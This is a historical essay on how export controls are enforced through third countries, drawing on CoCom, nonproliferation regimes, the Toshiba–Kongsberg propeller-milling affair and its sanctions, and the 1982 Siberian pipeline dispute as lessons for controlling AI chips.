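# Enforcing Export Controls Through Third Countries: Cold War and Nonproliferation Precedents and Their Lessons for AI Chips

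## Why export controls depend on other countries

An export control is a law that forbids a firm to send certain goods or technical knowledge abroad without a licence from its government. Weapons are the obvious case. Dual-use goods, such as computers, machine tools and jet engines, are harder cases because they have both civilian and military uses. American export restrictions go back to 1775, but the country's first peacetime export control law was the Export Control Act of 1949, according to *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions* (Aoi, 2016). Congress passed the 1949 act with the Soviet Union and its allies in mind.

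A government can enforce export controls fairly well on its own territory. But a rival that it bars from buying an AI chip, a processor built for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models, still has three ways to get the computing power. Firms in an allied country may sell it a comparable chip. A trader abroad who bought the original chip lawfully may relabel the box and resell it. Or a company may install the chip in a data centre in another country and rent out its use over the internet, so that the rival never takes possession of it. In each case the decisive act happens abroad, where foreign officials must notice it and have a law against it.

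The *controlling state* is the government that wants its export control enforced. In most of the cases below, this is the United States. A *supplier state* is a country whose own firms make the controlled goods or the equipment needed to make them. A *transit state* is a country that the goods pass through on their way elsewhere. A *host state* is a country with data centres containing AI chips, whose computing power foreign customers may rent. One country can be all of these at once.

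*Diversion* means sending goods to a user or a use other than the one the buyer declared or the government licensed. *Re-export* means shipping controlled goods from one foreign country to another, which may be legal. Two tools exist mainly to catch diversion. An *end-use check* is a visit to confirm that the goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as declared. A *catch-all control* requires a licence even for goods that are not on a control list, when the exporter knows, or the government has told it, that they are meant for a forbidden use.

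A control also becomes pointless if the rival can buy something comparable from a supplier the control doesn't cover, a problem specialists call *foreign availability*. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a chapter of an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, gives an example. In July 1978 President Carter refused the American firm Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He reversed himself the following April, but the contract eventually went to a French firm, even though France belonged to the body that was supposed to keep allies from undercutting one another.

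### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, operated in Paris from January 1950 until 1994. It began with the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. West Germany, Canada, Norway and Denmark soon followed, and Japan joined in the early 1950s. By 1991 its seventeen members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland stayed out to protect their neutrality. Their absence mattered because Sweden and Switzerland were major alternative sources of some goods on CoCom's lists, and their cooperation was informal and not very predictable.

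CoCom had no treaty and probably no founding document. Its members called it a gentlemen's agreement and kept its workings secret. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that a formal organisation would probably collapse, since parliaments would have to debate the embargo openly and the French would not publicly acknowledge membership. The members therefore chose to keep CoCom informal even though this weakened it, and American officials who disliked the arrangement still thought it unwise to press for anything stronger.

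The members kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. They rarely argued about the first two. The industrial list covered dual-use goods, and in the 1970s it had three categories: items under embargo, items members could sell in limited quantities, and items they could sell freely if they monitored the end use and reported the sale. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 270 in 1951, during the Korean War, and shrank to 149 by 1976.

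A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a communist country applied to its own government. If that government approved, it took the request to the weekly meeting in Paris, where every other member had to agree. The members approved 836 of the 1,087 requests before them in 1977 and rejected 31. Most of the rest were still pending at the end of the year. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 rejected requests. It also submitted well over a third of all requests, largely because American firms dominated the computer market. Allies noticed, and some suspected that Washington held up their sales to help its own companies. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the members stopped granting exceptions to the general embargo for the Soviet Union, though not for Eastern Europe.

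CoCom's unanimity rule formally gave each member a veto, but a member that lost the argument could declare the sale a matter of national interest and go ahead. A State Department official counted about a dozen such cases in thirty years. More often, a government that expected objections did not submit the case to CoCom. Britain, for example, dealt directly with other governments when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

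Once CoCom had agreed its lists, each government wrote them into its own law, issued its own licences and prosecuted its own offenders. Penalties varied widely. The maximum under Britain's export order of 1989 was a fine of £2,000 and two years in prison, according to Raanan (1991), in *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a study of CoCom's legal position. In the United States, an individual faced up to ten years in prison, and a company faced a fine of up to $1 million or five times the value of the goods, whichever was greater. CoCom itself had no inspectors and could not punish anyone, including members whose firms cheated or whose officials ignored violations.

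CoCom did document trade in controlled goods between its members. Before an item moved from one member country to another, the importer gave the exporter a certificate, endorsed by the importer's government, promising not to re-export the item without permission. The importing government therefore knew the goods were coming and took responsibility for them. But the scheme still relied on exporters to declare honestly what they were selling. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* (2008), a short paper written in the early 1980s but released much later, called this reliance on self-reporting perhaps the greatest limit on CoCom's effectiveness. In the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale of those same years, a Japanese and a Norwegian firm supplied the Soviet Union with machinery for milling submarine propellers.

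Raanan thinks sovereign states more likely went along with the committee, which had no power over them, because of American pressure than because of a shared outlook. That explanation fits the early years well, but it fits the late 1970s less well, when the pressure had weakened and European and Japanese officials still called the committee useful despite their complaints. Japan, for example, could point to the committee's list when Moscow or Beijing asked for something it did not want to sell. Some of the compliance was therefore self-interested, and a controlling state cannot count on self-interest where the other government sees nothing to gain.

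### Nuclear controls in 2003

Controls on nuclear goods were organized in much the same way. Exporting countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's nuclear test of 1974, and it had 40 members by 2002. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), a review by the US Congress's audit office, described it and the similar groups for missiles, chemical and biological goods, and conventional arms as voluntary and non-binding. Members agreed on guidelines by consensus and carried them out through their own laws. Across the four groups, some members took as long as a year to write an agreed change into law, leaving a gap that buyers could exploit. Only the group for chemical and biological goods required its members to have catch-all controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had no direct means to stop Russia from selling nuclear fuel to India, a sale that Washington considered a breach of Russia's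 commitment.

The network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan, which sold centrifuge technology for enriching uranium, also used countries with even weaker controls than the members had. *Current and Future Challenges for Asian Nonproliferation Export Controls* (Jones, 2004) called Malaysia's system rudimentary "at best", and *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005) counted both Malaysia and South Africa as states that had not adequately implemented nuclear controls. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2010, but South Africa's inclusion suggests that missing laws were not the whole problem. Dubai served as a transit point for the network, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. In October 2003 the German-flagged ship *BBC China*, carrying cargo from Dubai to Libya, made an unscheduled stop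 at the Italian port of Taranto. The equipment recovered from it helped bring the network down, according to *AQ Khan Redux* from RUSI, a London defence institute.

### The levers

When another country is unwilling or unable to help, a controlling state still has ways to influence it. The most direct is to apply its own law abroad. The United States claims authority over goods of American origin wherever they are. In the 1970s, a French firm that wanted to re-export something it had bought under a US licence had to apply to Washington for a new one, as though it were an American company. The claim also covered foreign products with American parts and, in certain cases, products with no American content if the maker had used American technical data. Today's *foreign direct product rule*, which subjects foreign-made goods to US licensing if their makers used US technology or equipment, rests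 on the same idea.

Allies tolerated these American claims at first because they had nowhere else to buy, but they objected as they caught up. *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a National Academies chapter from the later 1980s, examined Canada, France, Japan, Britain and West Germany and found that all five rejected the claims. Canada, France and Britain had even passed laws to protect their sovereignty against them.

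A controlling state can offer access to its technology as a reward or threaten to withhold it. A provision of US law known as section 5(k) let the United States offer easier licensing to countries outside CoCom that built comparable controls, and officials granted the benefits in stages as each country made progress. A controlling state can also threaten to cut off access to its market. That can frighten a large manufacturer that sells there, but it matters little to a trading company with a rented office and no customers there.

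The United States used aid to build CoCom. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, while trade between Western and Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut off aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods eastward. Washington never carried out the threat, and it is unclear whether this was because the threat worked or because successive administrations preferred not to quarrel with allies. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and American leverage was weakening.

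Dependence on American protection lasted longer and had a similar effect, notably in Japan. The controlling state can also share intelligence, which helps most when the other government is willing to act but does not know what is passing through its ports. It can also embarrass governments by publicizing their trade. The State Department's annual report under the Battle Act listed countries' sales to the Soviet bloc, including the goods and their values, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought the prospect of appearing in it may have deterred some sales. Publicity has a drawback where cooperation depends on secrecy, as it did in CoCom.

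### Pressing a firm and pressing its government

Some of these levers act on a company and others on the state it belongs to. The difference runs through every episode that follows.

A state that controls exports can often penalize a foreign firm on its own. When the Spanish company Piher Semiconductores re-exported $2.4 million worth of American test equipment and semiconductors to Cuba and the Soviet Union, the United States fined it $1 million, put it on five years' probation and suspended its right to import American goods. The United States could also put an offender on a published list of denied parties, after which any company that joined it in a forbidden export risked the same penalties. These sanctions are serious for a firm that needs American supplies, but they do much less to a front company, which can close one week and reopen the next under another name.

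Pressure on a foreign firm also soon draws in its government. In June 1982 President Reagan extended an embargo on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to cover the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and foreign firms producing under American licence. European governments saw this as an attack on their own authority, and he withdrew the order in November.

Only a government can search a warehouse on its territory, hold a ship in its harbour or make diversion a crime. A state that wants its export controls to stop future shipments as well as punish past ones will eventually need that government's help. Threatening the government's aid or security to get that help can damage a relationship that serves many other purposes. This is why American officials treated evidence of violations by CoCom governments as highly sensitive and preferred to settle such matters quietly at a high level.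 Threats are also of little use when a government is willing to help but has no law to apply. In that case, statutes must be drafted and customs officers trained, which takes longer.

The main episodes, by date:

| Date | Episode |
|---|---|
| June–November 1982 | The United States extends its Soviet pipeline embargo to foreign firms, then withdraws it |
| Early 1980s | Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supply the Soviet Union with propeller-milling equipment; the affair becomes public in 1987 |
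| 1986–1989 | Switzerland, Sweden, Finland, Austria and Singapore receive US licensing benefits in return for controls |
| 2003 | The United States launches the Proliferation Security Initiative, for stopping weapons-related shipments; the *BBC China* stops at Taranto |
| 2004 | The UN Security Council adopts Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have export controls |
| 2010 | Malaysia passes its Strategic Trade Act |
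| 2025–2026 | The United States presses third countries over the resale and hosting of AI chips |

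## Proving a violation to an allied government: the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

Each CoCom member policed its own firms, so when a firm lied to its ministry, the other members could do little except persuade that government to look again. In the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair, the United States had to persuade two allies at once. Norway confirmed the breach within a few months of hearing about it, while Japan denied it for about a year.

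The propeller-milling machines mattered because smoother, more precisely shaped blades make submarines quieter. A fast-turning propeller creates vapour bubbles that collapse noisily, and navies listen for that noise to find submarines. To cut quieter blades, a milling machine has to make several independent movements, called axes, at once, directed by a computer known as a numerical controller. In the early 1980s, CoCom's rules let members sell the Soviet Union controllers for two axes, or for three with special permission.

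### The sale

*Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study from the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, dates the start of the deal to autumn 1979. The Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, to find a supplier. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a toolmaker just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba Corporation. The two sides agreed on four machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high, could move nine axes at once and could shape propellers up to eleven metres across. The Soviet buyers insisted on controllers from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker that had recently won its first large Soviet order. They also made clear that they wanted better equipment than export rules allowed. Kongsberg signed its part of the deal, worth about $2 million, on 24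 April 1981.

Wako Koeki had already drawn the attention of Japanese export officials by trading with Vietnam, so C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, handled the export. C. Itoh apparently did not know what it was shipping.

Toshiba Machine did know. It had refused a similar Soviet request in the mid-1970s, and a French competitor, Ratier-Forest, apparently took the order. When the Soviets came back, the company's president told his export sales manager to "do what had to be done to get the business". Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* took this from an inquiry that Toshiba Corporation had commissioned from a New York law firm. The inquiry also found that nobody at the parent company had known, which deserves some caution because Congress was considering a ban on the parent's exports to the United States.

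Kongsberg sold the controllers to survive. Its data division, which made them, had hardly ever turned a profit and faced closure. Bernard John Green, the Briton who ran the division's sales to communist countries, later said it would have lost the order if it had followed the rules. Wicken adds that many European engineers shared the suspicion that the rules mainly protected American industry.

Each firm then described its goods to its own government as something simpler. Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a two-axis model, the TDP 70/110, which a civilian plant in Leningrad would use to improve the electricity supply. It was actually exporting the MBP-110. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that it was supplying the two-axis version of its NC 2000 controller. When Soviet officials came to see the machines work,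 Toshiba's engineers demonstrated only the simple functions during working hours and showed them the rest once the plant was empty.

Both ministries approved the exports. Neither country's customs service could inspect such goods, so officials checked the companies' papers, which were false. Toshiba Machine delivered the equipment in 1983 and the first half of 1984, and two machines were in place at Leningrad's Baltic shipyard by December 1983, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg's staff restored the advanced controls there and trained the operators. The contract included five years of service and spare parts.

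Toshiba Machine later sold four smaller five-axis machines without Kongsberg for $10.7 million, declaring them as drilling machines. They were even better suited to making submarine propellers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*. All four were running by late 1984.

### A letter, an inquiry and two denials

In December 1985 Kazuo Kumagai, who had been Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow, wrote to CoCom describing the sale. Wicken repeats an allegation that Kumagai had first asked Toshiba for money to keep quiet. Kumagai denied this in The Christian Science Monitor's *Toshiba whistle-blower defends decision to expose company*. He admitted he was one of the culprits, but said he had done "dirty work" for his firm for years, the firm had then passed him over for promotion, and his anger had made him think again about what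 he was doing.

In a rival account, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced this to the machines. King's College London reports both accounts and allows that both may be true. The dates make the letter the more likely starting point. CoCom told Japan about it the same month, whereas the CIA learned of the sale in 1986, according to *Taking Toshiba Public* (Warrock, 1988), a Harvard teaching case that the agency funded.

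MITI questioned Toshiba Machine early that year. The managers stuck to their story while employees burned documents in the factory furnaces, and MITI closed its inquiry. MITI was not well placed to investigate because it had approved the export itself. A Japanese police official also told The Christian Science Monitor that whenever the police had asked MITI about a suspicious sale, it had answered that the sale did not break CoCom's rules.

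American officials meanwhile had to convince one another. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a retrospective in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* by an analyst whose name the agency withholds, describes a senior Defense Department official who said that he knew Kongsberg and that the company was clean, until the evidence changed his mind. Senior State Department officials were in such a hurry to brief Tokyo that they asked the CIA to bypass the department's own intelligence bureau and its Japan desk.

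The Japanese government rejected the first American protest in 1986. In December Fred Iklé, an under secretary of defense, returned with fuller intelligence. The government rejected that too, relying on information from Toshiba.

The retrospective distinguishes an intelligence case from a legal case. Reports from secret sources may convince an analyst that a sale took place and still be useless to a prosecutor, who needs documents and witnesses. One deputy assistant secretary of defense wanted the CIA to brief only what it could prove in court. That rule would have ended the Toshiba case at the start, because the proof was in the two companies' offices, where only Japanese and Norwegian police could seize it.

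### Why Norway moved first

The Americans told Norway's delegation about Kongsberg at a CoCom meeting on 26 and 27 January 1987. The Norwegian government was sceptical. Johan Jørgen Holst, the defence minister, later explained that earlier allegations against Norwegian firms had "turned out on closer examination not to hold water". Part of the American delegation had not known about the charge beforehand, which made it look less serious. Norway's trade ministry reviewed Kongsberg's export applications and found no sign of a breach, but the company had lied in those applications, so the review was unlikely to reveal one.

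But the Norwegians looked beyond the applications. The Americans sent more detail in February, and on the 27th the foreign ministry referred the matter to the director of public prosecutions. By 21 March police were searching Kongsberg's archives for its Soviet contracts. At the end of the month the lead investigators flew to the United States to hear the Americans' evidence, and soon afterwards they confirmed the allegation.

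Norway also had reasons to act quickly. Washington was hinting at penalties against Kongsberg, Norway's leading arms maker, and in April the US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, spent most of a forty-minute meeting with Holst on the subject. State ownership probably made the affair harder for the government to disown. It may also have limited the inquiry. King's College London reports that Kongsberg's links to the state made investigators reluctant to examine what its management had known.

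Japan did not admit the breach until the case became public. On 12 March Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official about to leave office, told Congress that two firms from two CoCom countries had done decisive damage to American security. Someone then gave the firms' names to *The Washington Times*, which ran the story on 20 March. MITI reopened its inquiry, and Toshiba Machine again sent it false statements stamped with the company president's seal. A month later Japanese police seized company documents and employees' diaries and began questioning staff, one of them for 22 days. The Japanese government admitted the breach between May and July.

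Wicken credits a direct approach by Weinberger to his Japanese counterpart, while the CIA chronology places the Japanese investigation after the first press reports. Both the approach and the press reports may have mattered. Neither account suggests that the evidence had improved much since December, so refusing had probably become politically harder. In both countries, the truth came out within weeks of police entering the company.

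### What the Norwegian police found

As Congress moved towards sanctions, Norway widened its inquiry to every controller Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union. It published the results partly to head off American punishment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. The police collected about 10,000 pages of material and presented their report on 13 October 1987. They judged that 112 of the 141 controllers sold between 1974 and 1987 violated CoCom's rules.

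Most of the controllers had passed through other allied countries. Kongsberg sold them to machine-tool makers, which fitted them to their own machines and then exported the machines. The police named Ratier-Forest in France, Schiess, Dörries and Donauwerke in West Germany, Innocenti in Italy and KTM in Britain, as well as Toshiba Machine. The police also found signs that American firms might have broken the rules, and they passed this information to Washington.

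The figure of 112 overstates the harm. The police seem to have reached it by counting all 141 controllers as breaches except the 29 that Wicken lists as two-axis models. Their count includes 32 units that Kongsberg sold before CoCom's members settled in 1976 whether the rules covered computerized controllers, and the police wrote that Kongsberg could not be blamed for those. It also includes 55 three-axis units, which Western governments commonly licensed on request, though Kongsberg had not asked. Wicken counts 17 controllers that gave the Soviet Union something CoCom would not have accepted. Only four of these were in the Toshiba sale that caused the scandal. Another three were for a plant at Volgodonsk from 1978, and ten were five-axis units for French machines.

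Norway in turn asked allies for evidence, but only West Germany cooperated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Japan had not yet let Norwegian police interview several Japanese involved in the affair. The police also found that officials at Norway's own trade ministry had destroyed many of the relevant documents.

### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

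The Pentagon said that they had, and that undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion. Speakers in Congress put the cost at $20 billion to $30 billion, and King's College London cites allegations of up to $100 billion. Some politicians claimed that the sale alone had cut the submarines' noise to a twentieth of its previous level. They described an American submarine that had followed a noisy Soviet boat into port and heard it come out much quieter.

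Many naval experts in both countries attributed the quieter Soviet submarines to more gradual improvements. Soviet designers had been quietening their submarines since the later 1960s, and Norwegian defence researchers estimated that a long series of small changes had halved the noise about every three years. Wicken concludes from Norwegian military assessments that machinery was the main source of noise in nuclear submarines, ahead of the propeller. The United States still finished its submarine propellers largely by hand, and American and Norwegian experts seem to have agreed that Soviet workers could do the same, though slowly.

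Espionage was another possible explanation for the quieter Soviet submarines. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, had sold secrets to Moscow for some 17 years before his arrest in 1985. Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Admiral James Watkins, the Navy's top officer, thought the greatest potential damage was to anti-submarine warfare. John Lehman, the navy secretary, later held the Walker ring responsible "in no small measure" for the quieter submarines. According to Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, Walker's information showed Moscow that the Americans were tracking its submarines by their propeller noise, and Moscow then went looking for machine tools. If so, the spying led to the order, and the machines may still have helped make the submarines quieter.

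The sequence of events settles part of the dispute:

| Date | Machine tools | New Soviet submarines |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1976 | Kongsberg controllers for five-axis French machines reach Soviet users, including the Baltic yard | |
| Late 1970s | | Victor III |
| 1981 | Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg agree the sale | Oscar |
| 1982 | | Kilo |
| 1983 | First two Toshiba machines in place by December | Typhoon |
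| 1984 | Four smaller Toshiba machines running by late in the year | Sierra |
| 1985 | | Mike, Akula, Delta IV |

The Victor III had already alarmed the US Navy in the late 1970s, according to National Security Journal's *Russia's Victor III-Class Submarine Has a Message for the U.S. Navy*. *The Third Battle*, Cote's history of American anti-submarine warfare, dates the start of "acoustic parity" to 1980. The Toshiba machines arrived too late to have caused either development. They could have cut propellers for the boats that appeared from 1984 onwards, but the Soviet Union must have begun designing those boats well before the machines arrived.

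Western tools may still have made a difference. The Baltic yard had 1970s-type Kongsberg controllers long before the Toshiba sale, and Toshiba employees who visited the yard said they saw a French machine cutting a "very twisted propeller" suited to a quiet submarine. It is unclear whether the yard used its French machines for submarines in the 1970s. Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the navy, said that the Soviets had mostly not stolen or bought their submarine advances from the United States. He made exceptions for acoustics and production technology, which includes milling machines.

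The Norwegian government's position fits the dates best. It held that the Soviet Union already knew how to make quiet propellers and that the machines let it make many more of them, for a fleet of about 300 submarines. That damage was serious, but nobody could reliably estimate its cost. The US Navy had already increased its research on new detection systems, with about $15 billion spent or budgeted for 1983 to 1987, so it would have paid much of that cost anyway.

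The larger claims also lost Washington some goodwill. In July 1987 Jarl Johnsen, a defence researcher who had advised Norway's technical committee on the affair, said publicly that the Americans were exaggerating. His superior softened the remark, but Norwegian newspapers reported it. According to the CIA retrospective, many in the Defense Department were using and leaking the intelligence to argue for more spending on submarines. Washington did not need the larger claims to prove a violation, because the machines had nine axes, which exceeded the limit regardless of how they were later used.

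### Evidence, sources and delay

A second case against Toshiba shows how much the police searches had mattered. In August 1987 the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency found what the retrospective calls strong but not conclusive evidence that Toshiba Corporation itself had transferred microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. American officials took the evidence to Tokyo, which promised a complete investigation and by October had denied any wrongdoing. One official said that General Colin Powell left a briefing unconvinced and worried about how thin the evidence was. The retrospective mentions no insider and no police raid in this case, and the Japanese denial stood.

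To justify a search, an allied government needs to know the company, the contract, the true model and where the goods ended up. It does not need a finished legal case from abroad. It also matters whom the controlling state approaches. In early 1986 the allegation went to the ministry that had issued the licence. The ministry questioned the company, and the company burned its records. Norway's trade ministry found nothing either, but Norwegian prosecutors had the case within five weeks. A controlling state would do better to press for a police search before anyone questions the company.

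Sharing the evidence puts its source at risk. The Japanese press scrutinized Kumagai's motives, and one editorial writer supposed that he must have had "some huge grudge". Secret sources face worse, and when the CIA released the retrospective in 2014, it still withheld part of the passage on the quality of its evidence. Briefing more people also gave the agency less control over the information. It gave Congress the same briefings as the White House, and from late 1987 members of both leaked whatever helped their side. Yet a leak created the pressure that got Tokyo to act, after a year of confidential protests had failed.

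By the time Kumagai wrote his letter, the machines had probably been running for a year or more. Even an immediate investigation could not have kept them out of Leningrad, though it might have saved the documents that Toshiba Machine burned and shortened the five years of servicing. Kongsberg had closed its data division in 1985, and the division's former head had left the company. Breaking CoCom's rules was not a crime under Norwegian law, so prosecutors charged Green with giving the trade ministry false information. In 1987 the two governments could not get the machines back, but they could still punish those responsible and tighten their laws.

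## Choosing a penalty: the Toshiba–Kongsberg sanctions and the Siberian pipeline dispute

By 1987 Washington had already tried once that decade to punish firms in allied countries for selling to the Soviet Union. In 1982 it cut off American supplies to European companies building compressors for a Siberian gas pipeline, but it gave up before the end of the year. The European governments had never agreed to the rule Washington was trying to enforce, and several told their companies to disregard it. Japan and Norway, by contrast, had agreed to the rule that Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg broke.

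### What Japan and Norway did themselves

On 15 May 1987, before any trial, Japan's trade ministry, MITI, barred Toshiba Machine from all business with fourteen Soviet-bloc countries for a year, including spare parts and repairs. It barred C. Itoh, the trading house that had handled the export, from selling machine tools to those countries for three months. It sent a warning letter to Wako Koeki, which had brought buyer and seller together. *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions*, a packet that the White House Office of Management and Budget circulated in September 1987, lists these steps. Toshiba Machine's president resigned on 15 May, and the chairman and the chief executive of its parent company, Toshiba Corporation, resigned on 1 July.

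In the criminal case, a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. The fine was less than a thousandth of the price of the four large machines.

In Norway, Kongsberg closed Kongsberg Trading Company, the subsidiary involved in the sale, along with its Moscow office. The parent firm ended all trade with the Warsaw Pact, replaced its chief executive and said it would never again employ anyone who had worked on sales to the Eastern bloc. Prosecutors charged only one of the eight people they investigated. The two-year time limit for export offences ran out on 4 June, which ruled out further charges of that kind.

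Both governments then changed their laws:

| | Japan | Norway (as announced in June 1987) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prison sentence | Raised from three years to five | Raised to five years, plus fines |
| Time limit for prosecution | Raised to five years | Raised from two years to ten |
| Longest ban on exporting | Raised from one year to three | |
| New matters under control | Services as well as goods | Services, technology, transit and exports to third countries |
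| Who can face charges | | Companies, individuals and accessories, including for negligence |
| Staff | Control staff to double from 40 to 80 | Four more licensing officers; five to ten experts for customs |
| Checks | Inspectors may question firms other than the suspect; outside engineers advise on licences | Random checks of company procedures; more spot checks |

Japan's parliament passed its amendments on 4 September 1987, and Norway's passed a new export control act that December. Several of the changes dealt with failures the case had exposed. MITI had taken Toshiba Machine's word about which model it was exporting, so it brought in outside specialists who could check such claims. Kongsberg had sent most of its forbidden controllers through machine-tool makers in other allied countries, and the Norwegian government proposed to cover such indirect exports.

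### The fight over Toshiba in Congress

Congress wanted more than this. In late June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from the whole of Toshiba for two to five years. The ban would also have covered Kongsberg. A few days later, members of the House smashed a Toshiba radio-cassette recorder with sledgehammers on the Capitol grounds. The House's version of the trade bill, passed in April before the affair became a scandal in Washington, left the choice of penalty to the president.

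The Reagan administration opposed any mandatory penalty. It argued in position papers that allies would have less reason to improve their controls if Congress punished their companies anyway, and that allied governments might retaliate against American trade. Officials also wanted to judge each case on its facts, including the cost to the United States. A statement of 18 September (Reagan Library, 1987) placed the main responsibility on allied governments, whose control systems had failed, and credited Japan and Norway with fixing theirs.

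Some of the opposition came from officials who favoured strict controls on technology exports. Stephen Bryen, who ran the Pentagon's office for stopping such transfers, thought the sale had done great harm. But in an interview with Multinational Monitor (1987), he objected that Congress was inventing a punishment after the offence. He also thought licensing gave the United States its real leverage over allies, because they wanted American technology and would cooperate to some extent to get it. The administration had already used some of that leverage. It declined to renew a distribution licence for one of Toshiba's American subsidiaries, audited the company's controls and reviewed defence contracts for which Toshiba and Kongsberg were competing.

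Toshiba's American customers probably did more than the administration to change the bill. Toshiba sold $2.6 billion in goods in the United States in 1986, only a little over a tenth of its worldwide revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle*. The company could have survived losing those sales, but some of its customers were less sure they could survive without its parts. Apple bought its laser printers from a Toshiba subsidiary, and all of the printer maker Dataproducts' laser printers used Toshiba engines. Some firms lobbied quietly to hide their dependence on one supplier from competitors.

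Tektronix, an Oregon electronics company, could have replaced the Toshiba motors in its printers but not Toshiba's memory chips, because other chipmakers could not supply enough. It formed a lobbying team with Hewlett-Packard, AT&T and Compaq, which won assurances that a ban on government purchases would not cover American products containing Toshiba components. The Los Angeles Times' *Intense Lobbying Cools U.S. Anger at Toshiba* reports that members of Congress heard from employers in their own districts, and that most of those employers avoided coordinating with Toshiba because its name had become toxic.

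Toshiba spent heavily as well. It paid one law firm, Mudge Rose, $4.3 million for a year's work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Corp. Paid Lobbyists Millions to Soften Sanctions*, and Senator John Heinz said the campaign's true cost was more than $9 million. The firm's lead lawyer said most of its fee covered the inquiry that cleared the parent company and a new compliance programme. Some of the figures circulated were inflated. Congressional aides said a ban could cost Toshiba $20 billion in sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges*, but five years of American sales at the 1986 level would have totalled about $13 billion.

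### Parent or subsidiary

The lobbyists' main legal argument was that Congress should not punish a parent company for what its subsidiary had done. *The Toshiba Case* observes that Tokyo's argument against sanctions rested on the parent's ignorance of the sale. This made a separate allegation about microelectronics especially important. Congressional sources said intelligence analysts had linked Toshiba itself to the sale of a chip factory to Czechoslovakia in 1979 and a chip assembly line to East Germany in 1986. Toshiba denied it, and the administration said there was no compelling evidence.

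There is a case for punishing a parent company even if it did not know about its subsidiary's offence. A parent can usually inspect a subsidiary's books and replace its managers, and it has more to lose in a large foreign market than the subsidiary does. If the penalty stops at the subsidiary, a corporate group can leave its riskiest sales to a small company whose loss would do it little harm. But punishing the parent also hurts workers and customers who had nothing to do with the offence, and in Toshiba's case many of those workers and customers were American voters.

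House and Senate negotiators agreed on a compromise on the sanctions on 31 March 1988, a day after three senior officials had threatened a veto over the Senate version, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trade Bill Conferees Vote Stiff Sanctions on Toshiba* (1988). Reagan vetoed the trade bill in May, but over a requirement that companies give notice of plant closures. Congress passed the bill again without that requirement, and he signed it on 23 August.

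The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 100-418* (1988) barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading from federal contracts and from selling anything in the United States for three years. The same penalties applied to any other foreign firm that the president found to have knowingly helped with the diversion. Their parent companies, Toshiba Corporation and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, lost only access to federal contracts, also for three years.

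The exceptions were wide. The president could not apply the sanctions to existing defence contracts, to essential defence goods that had no other supplier, or to goods essential to national security under joint production agreements. He also could not apply them to contracts signed before 30 June 1987, to spare parts, to routine servicing, to information and technology, or to components essential to American products. The electronics companies had asked for the exception for components.

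Estimates of the cost to Toshiba ranged from about $100 million to $200 million a year, whereas the Senate's ban would have closed off a market of more than $2.5 billion. The import ban on Kongsberg Trading came the year after the company closed. A separate defence spending law barred shops on American military bases from selling Toshiba goods until December 1991, except microwave ovens made in the United States, according to notes to the US Code on Justia.

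Japanese ministers called the sanctions "deplorable" because Japan had already punished the company, and they argued that stopping exports from Japan was their job. The complaint had some merit, but a fine of only $15,000 weakened the case for leaving the matter to Japan.

### Imposing a rule the allies had not accepted

The pipeline dispute began after the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981. Reagan blamed Moscow and stopped American companies from selling the Soviet Union equipment for refining and moving oil and gas. The ban affected a planned 3,000-mile pipeline from Siberia that was to bring Western Europe another 40 billion cubic metres of gas a year.

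*Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold 1982), a briefing for Congress, explains how an American ban could reach a European project. Creusot-Loire in France, Mannesmann in West Germany, Nuovo Pignone in Italy and John Brown in Britain were to supply most of the compressors, the machines that push gas along the pipe. All four relied on General Electric patents for a crucial part, the rotors, which the ban stopped General Electric from shipping. But a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, held a licence to make them. Unless Washington could stop Alsthom, the ban would cost General Electric its sales without stopping the pipeline.

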